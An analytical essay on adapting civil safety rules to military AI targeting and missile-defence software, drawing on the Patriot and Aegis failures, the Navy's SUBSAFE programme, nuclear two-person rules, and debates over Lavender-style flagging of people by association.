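Most of the civil rules can govern planned strikes, but an army has to adapt nearly all of them first. In missile defence, several are useful only before the crew switches the system on. In *Machine Failing*, a study of four cases involving American military software, Ding (2024) warns that lessons from fields where safety comes first, such as air traffic control, "may not translate" to combat. The warning is sound because the civil rules rely on conditions that war often removes.

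### Conditions that war removes

In civil life, people usually find out about a serious mistake. A crash leaves wreckage, and a biopsy shows whether the radiologist was right. An army that kills the wrong man may record him as a combatant, and the record then seems to confirm the flag. If reviewers approve 905 flags, 50 of them wrong, and outsiders prove five of the mistakes, the army's records will show an error rate of 0.6% instead of the true 5.5%.

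Officials can stay silent for months even after a mistake as visible as the strike on the school in Minab. But an American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence of that strike almost immediately. A strike that kills a man alone on an empty road will get far less attention.

Civil operators also answer to an outside regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration can refuse to certify an aircraft, but the Pentagon writes its own directive on autonomous weapons and decides which systems comply. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House kept that arrangement by telling the Secretary of War to update the directive. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also calls for contracts that bar vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval. The clause would keep a company from switching off an army's software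 in the middle of a battle, but it would also keep a vendor that finds a dangerous fault from withdrawing the system without that approval.

Unlike a tumour, an enemy changes its appearance to fool the software. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, which never reach a reviewer. Decoys and borrowed phones cause false positives, so the error rate can rise within weeks even if the software stays the same.

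Civil rules also usually assume a safe fallback. Operators can shut down a reactor, and a pilot can abandon a landing and try again. In a planned strike, holding fire usually serves the same purpose. It can also work when troops are under fire, though not for a crew facing an incoming missile. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired brigadier general Houston Cantwell recalls flying one of two F-16s escorting an American convoy in Afghanistan in 2010, when the convoy came under fire from four directions in a town. The rules allowed the pilots to bomb the firing positions, but they held back for fear of killing civilians. The enemy fire was doing little damage, and a gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the positions.

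People who make mistakes in civilian jobs often suffer for them. A pilot is on board the aircraft, and a doctor can lose a licence. A targeting reviewer is usually far from the strike and may never learn who died.

### Strict regimes that armed forces already keep

Armed forces can create some of these conditions themselves. The US Navy did so after USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the exact cause is unknown, but the Navy believes at least one pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room.

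Thresher had about 3,000 joints of that type. At its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them, on the condition that the tests didn't delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. That implied more than 400 substandard joints across the submarine. The Navy had an error rate from a sample, as the Israeli army did with Lavender, and still sent the submarine to sea.

The programme that followed, SUBSAFE, is deliberately limited to keeping submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding. The Navy certifies a submarine only if records prove that the work met the requirements, so even good work doesn't count if its record is missing.

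Three independent offices run the US Navy's submarine programme. One manages cost and schedule, one sets the technical requirements, and one audits the work. In *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, Duryea lists cost and schedule pressures among the reasons for so much checking. Under an equivalent rule for targeting, the commander who wants targets could run the software, but would need the consent of an office that isn't judged on the number of strikes before lowering the software's threshold or shortening the review.

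From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains its ships, it has lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Better submarines probably account for part of the improvement. SUBSAFE also needed strengthening in the mid-1980s, when a review found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements.

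Nuclear weapons have a different safeguard. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) forbids anyone from being alone with one. Each of the two people present must be able to detect an incorrect act promptly and must step in to stop it. It is a violation if one person had the opportunity to tamper with the weapon, even if they did nothing. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team. The rule allows exceptions in emergencies, but a war plan exercise doesn't count as one.

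An army could copy those details by treating any approval that one person was able to make alone as a reportable breach, and by refusing to pair two novices. But the nuclear rule works because a trained person can see a colleague doing something wrong to a bomb. Two officers could follow every step of a target review and still approve the bakery driver with his cousin's phone as a target.

Both regimes show that armed forces will accept delay and expense for decades for the sake of safety, but they are weaker evidence that an army would do so to protect foreign civilians. SUBSAFE protects the Navy's own people, and Sullivan says that designers and senior managers routinely sail on a submarine's trials. Duryea's slides include the warning that "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice", whereas an honest mistake by someone reviewing targets kills other people.

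### Faults that users could not get fixed

Militaries don't always fix a known fault, even when it endangers their own side. The Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in its 12 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It shot down two aircraft, and in the third incident its radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Ding reports that tests had already shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training.

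Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. In the "waterfall" model, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and users test it near the end, when changes are expensive. The Aegis system on USS Vincennes was developed the same way. An engineer with combat experience wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. It didn't, so the crew had to compare readings to work out whether the Iranian airliner was climbing or descending.

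The official report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages, and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but nobody held the developers of its confusing touch-screen steering to account. Crew members had regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident, which should have been a warning.

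Four cases can't establish how much the waterfall model raises the risk. Most American military software followed it, including software that never caused an accident. Ding contrasts these cases with a flight-planning tool for the 2021 Kabul evacuation, whose developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. Ding accepts that a failure of this tool would have had milder consequences than failures in the other cases. Targeting software needs the same contact between users and developers, though the error rate would still need to be rechecked after every quick fix.

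### A verdict on each rule

| Civil rule | Planned strikes | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter error limits for worse outcomes | Change: set limits per flag and per day | Change: the software must meet the limit without a reviewer |
| Access to the basis of a recommendation | Change: add recent evidence that the software didn't use | Fails during an attack |
| Time available must exceed time needed | Carries over | Carries over, and usually requires automation |
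| Separate second review | Change: give the second reviewer different evidence | Fails during an attack |
| Seeded tests | Change: keep them away from weapons | Carries over in a simulator |
| Incident reporting | Change: also investigate a random sample of strikes | Carries over, if someone must act on the reports |
| Mandatory suspension | Change: stop only the affected kind of flag | Change: restrict the system before switching it off |

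The armed forces already set some error limits according to severity. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* caps the chance of a premature nuclear detonation at one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and at one in a million per accident. Engineers can test the switches and barriers that such figures depend on, but there is no comparable test for whether a man belongs to an armed group. An army may therefore never be able to show that its flags on named people meet a strict limit, and if it can't, it should keep those flags out of the approval queue.

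The nuclear handbook also treats safety and reliability as separate requirements. A weapon that always works when the president orders its use can still be unsafe. An army should likewise set a limit on wrong strikes and not let commanders relax it to hit more real targets.

American regulators expect some medical software to let users see the basis for a flag, but that would not have been enough at Minab. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that people checking the site against old data would hardly have suspected a mistake. They needed to compare a recent satellite image with an older one. A targeting rule therefore has to specify how recent the evidence must be, as well as where it came from.

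Only the nuclear time rule carries over to targeting unchanged. To apply it, an army needs honest measurements of how long a review takes and how long the strike can wait. Somebody other than the commander who wants the strike should decide the second figure. The army doesn't need to know which flags were right, and an enemy's camouflage doesn't affect the rule.

A second review needs the most change when the target is a person, because two reviewers can easily rely on the same misleading file. When the target is a launcher, it may be enough for a second trained person to examine the same sharp image separately. During a missile attack there is no time for either kind of review, but two teams can check the software's settings and the area it covers before the crew turns it on.

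Seeded tests can go wrong when the people being tested can predict them. Ding cites a US General Accounting Office report on military trials of Aegis, in which crews could work out roughly when a test threat would appear, what type it would be and which direction it would come from. An army that sends its fake files on a fixed schedule will have the same problem. It also has to replace old test cases as the enemy changes its methods.

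Incident reporting works for near misses, because the reviewer who stopped a wrong flag knows about it. It works badly for wrong strikes, since a reviewer can't report a mistake nobody noticed. The army therefore has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of strikes, using evidence from families, hospitals and outside groups. The findings also have to reach the developers. In missile defence, the loss of a friendly aircraft is hard to overlook, but the Patriot's history shows that people can know about a fault for years without fixing it.

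The best military model for suspension is what the Navy did after it lost Thresher. It immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive but didn't order them all into port. Suspending only the affected kind of flag follows the same logic.

A suspension also has to block the approval, because a busy officer can dismiss a warning. Officials reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. According to The New Arab, these were alerts within the Pentagon's own target-development platform, and officials ignored them for "expediency". Bloomberg's sources said Maven gave no such warnings, so the two reports may concern different software.

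In missile defence, switching the system off can lead to deaths, so the rule needs a step short of shutdown. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, because its timing error grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix. Ding says they gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without a restart. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) attributes the fix's late arrival to the difficulty of updating software in combat. Both explanations could be true. In either case, an order to restart the computer at fixed intervals would have limited the timing error until the fix arrived.

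### The objection from tempo

Many military practitioners think that rules like these ignore the harm delay can cause. David Deptula, who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules made the United States pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. Planners also told him that in 2015 it could take more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved.

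A war with China would be much faster, and Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. Reviewing 10,000 targets a day at 30 minutes each would take 833 people working six hours a day. CSIS argues that people can't keep up with the data and tempo of such a war, and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from every engagement.

Software may also protect civilians better than an unaided analyst. Palantir has demonstrated a tool that searches around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It can add phone locations, aid workers' reports and social media posts that analysts would struggle to review in time. If the software can find a family that the analyst missed, a rule that keeps it out of use could lead to their deaths.

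This is a strong argument for using software and preparing targets early, but a weak one against review. Half an hour is less than a thousandth of 45 days. Deptula objects to sending every strike to a four-star general and to demanding certainty of no collateral damage, but the rules above require neither. He also describes the main targets in a war with China as infrastructure, invasion forces and commanders in deep bunkers. Analysts can study many of these before the war, and a reviewer can quickly check a ship against its image. Reviewing 10,000 such targets at five minutes each would take 139 reviewers. These points don't justify a short review when the target is a man who lives at a known address in a crowded city.

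The civilian-detection tool is worth having, and it fits the civil safety rules well if its warnings can stop a strike. But users choose the data it searches and the search radius around the target, and the standard list of protected sites can be out of date, so a search that finds no civilians is poor evidence that none are there.

The objection is hardest to answer when an unfamiliar launcher appears and is about to fire at a town. Waiting may kill more people than a mistaken strike would, so the army has to accept a quick look at the image as its review, at least for objects its reviewers reliably recognise.

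### The objection to flagging people by association

Some critics of systems such as Lavender argue that no review can make it acceptable to mark people for possible attack because their phones, contacts and movements resemble those of fighters. A person can't avoid such suspicion by obeying the law. The errors also repeatedly affect the same groups, such as fighters' relatives. Even if the overall error rate after review is only 1%, it may be much higher for a man whose brother is a fighter.

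On this view, a good review could make matters worse, because it would give the practice a respectable procedure and the army could then expand the practice to tens of thousands of names. The review also reverses the burden of proof, since a man who has done nothing suspicious apart from answering his cousin's calls depends on a stranger finding evidence to clear him.

Intelligence officers can reply that they have always followed associations, for example by watching whom a known commander meets to find the rest of his unit. An analyst working by hand can also mistake a relative for a fighter. If the law allows an attack on a fighter whom analysts have properly identified, it seems odd to forbid the attack because software first suggested looking at him.

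That reply justifies using associations to decide where to look, but not counting them as evidence for an attack or putting a name in the approval queue because of a score. An analyst who follows a commander's contacts usually has some reason to suspect each one, while software can score a whole population, most of whom nobody had reason to suspect. The civil rules lead to a similar restriction, because an army that can't measure its errors on named people can't show that it meets an error limit.

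The critics' objection goes further than the civil rules. If an army could prove that only one flagged name in a thousand was wrong, the rules might allow those flags back into the queue, but many critics would still object to scoring a whole population for possible attack. Even if the army used the scores only for surveillance, it would be watching thousands of innocent people, and under pressure for more targets it could start using the same list for strikes.
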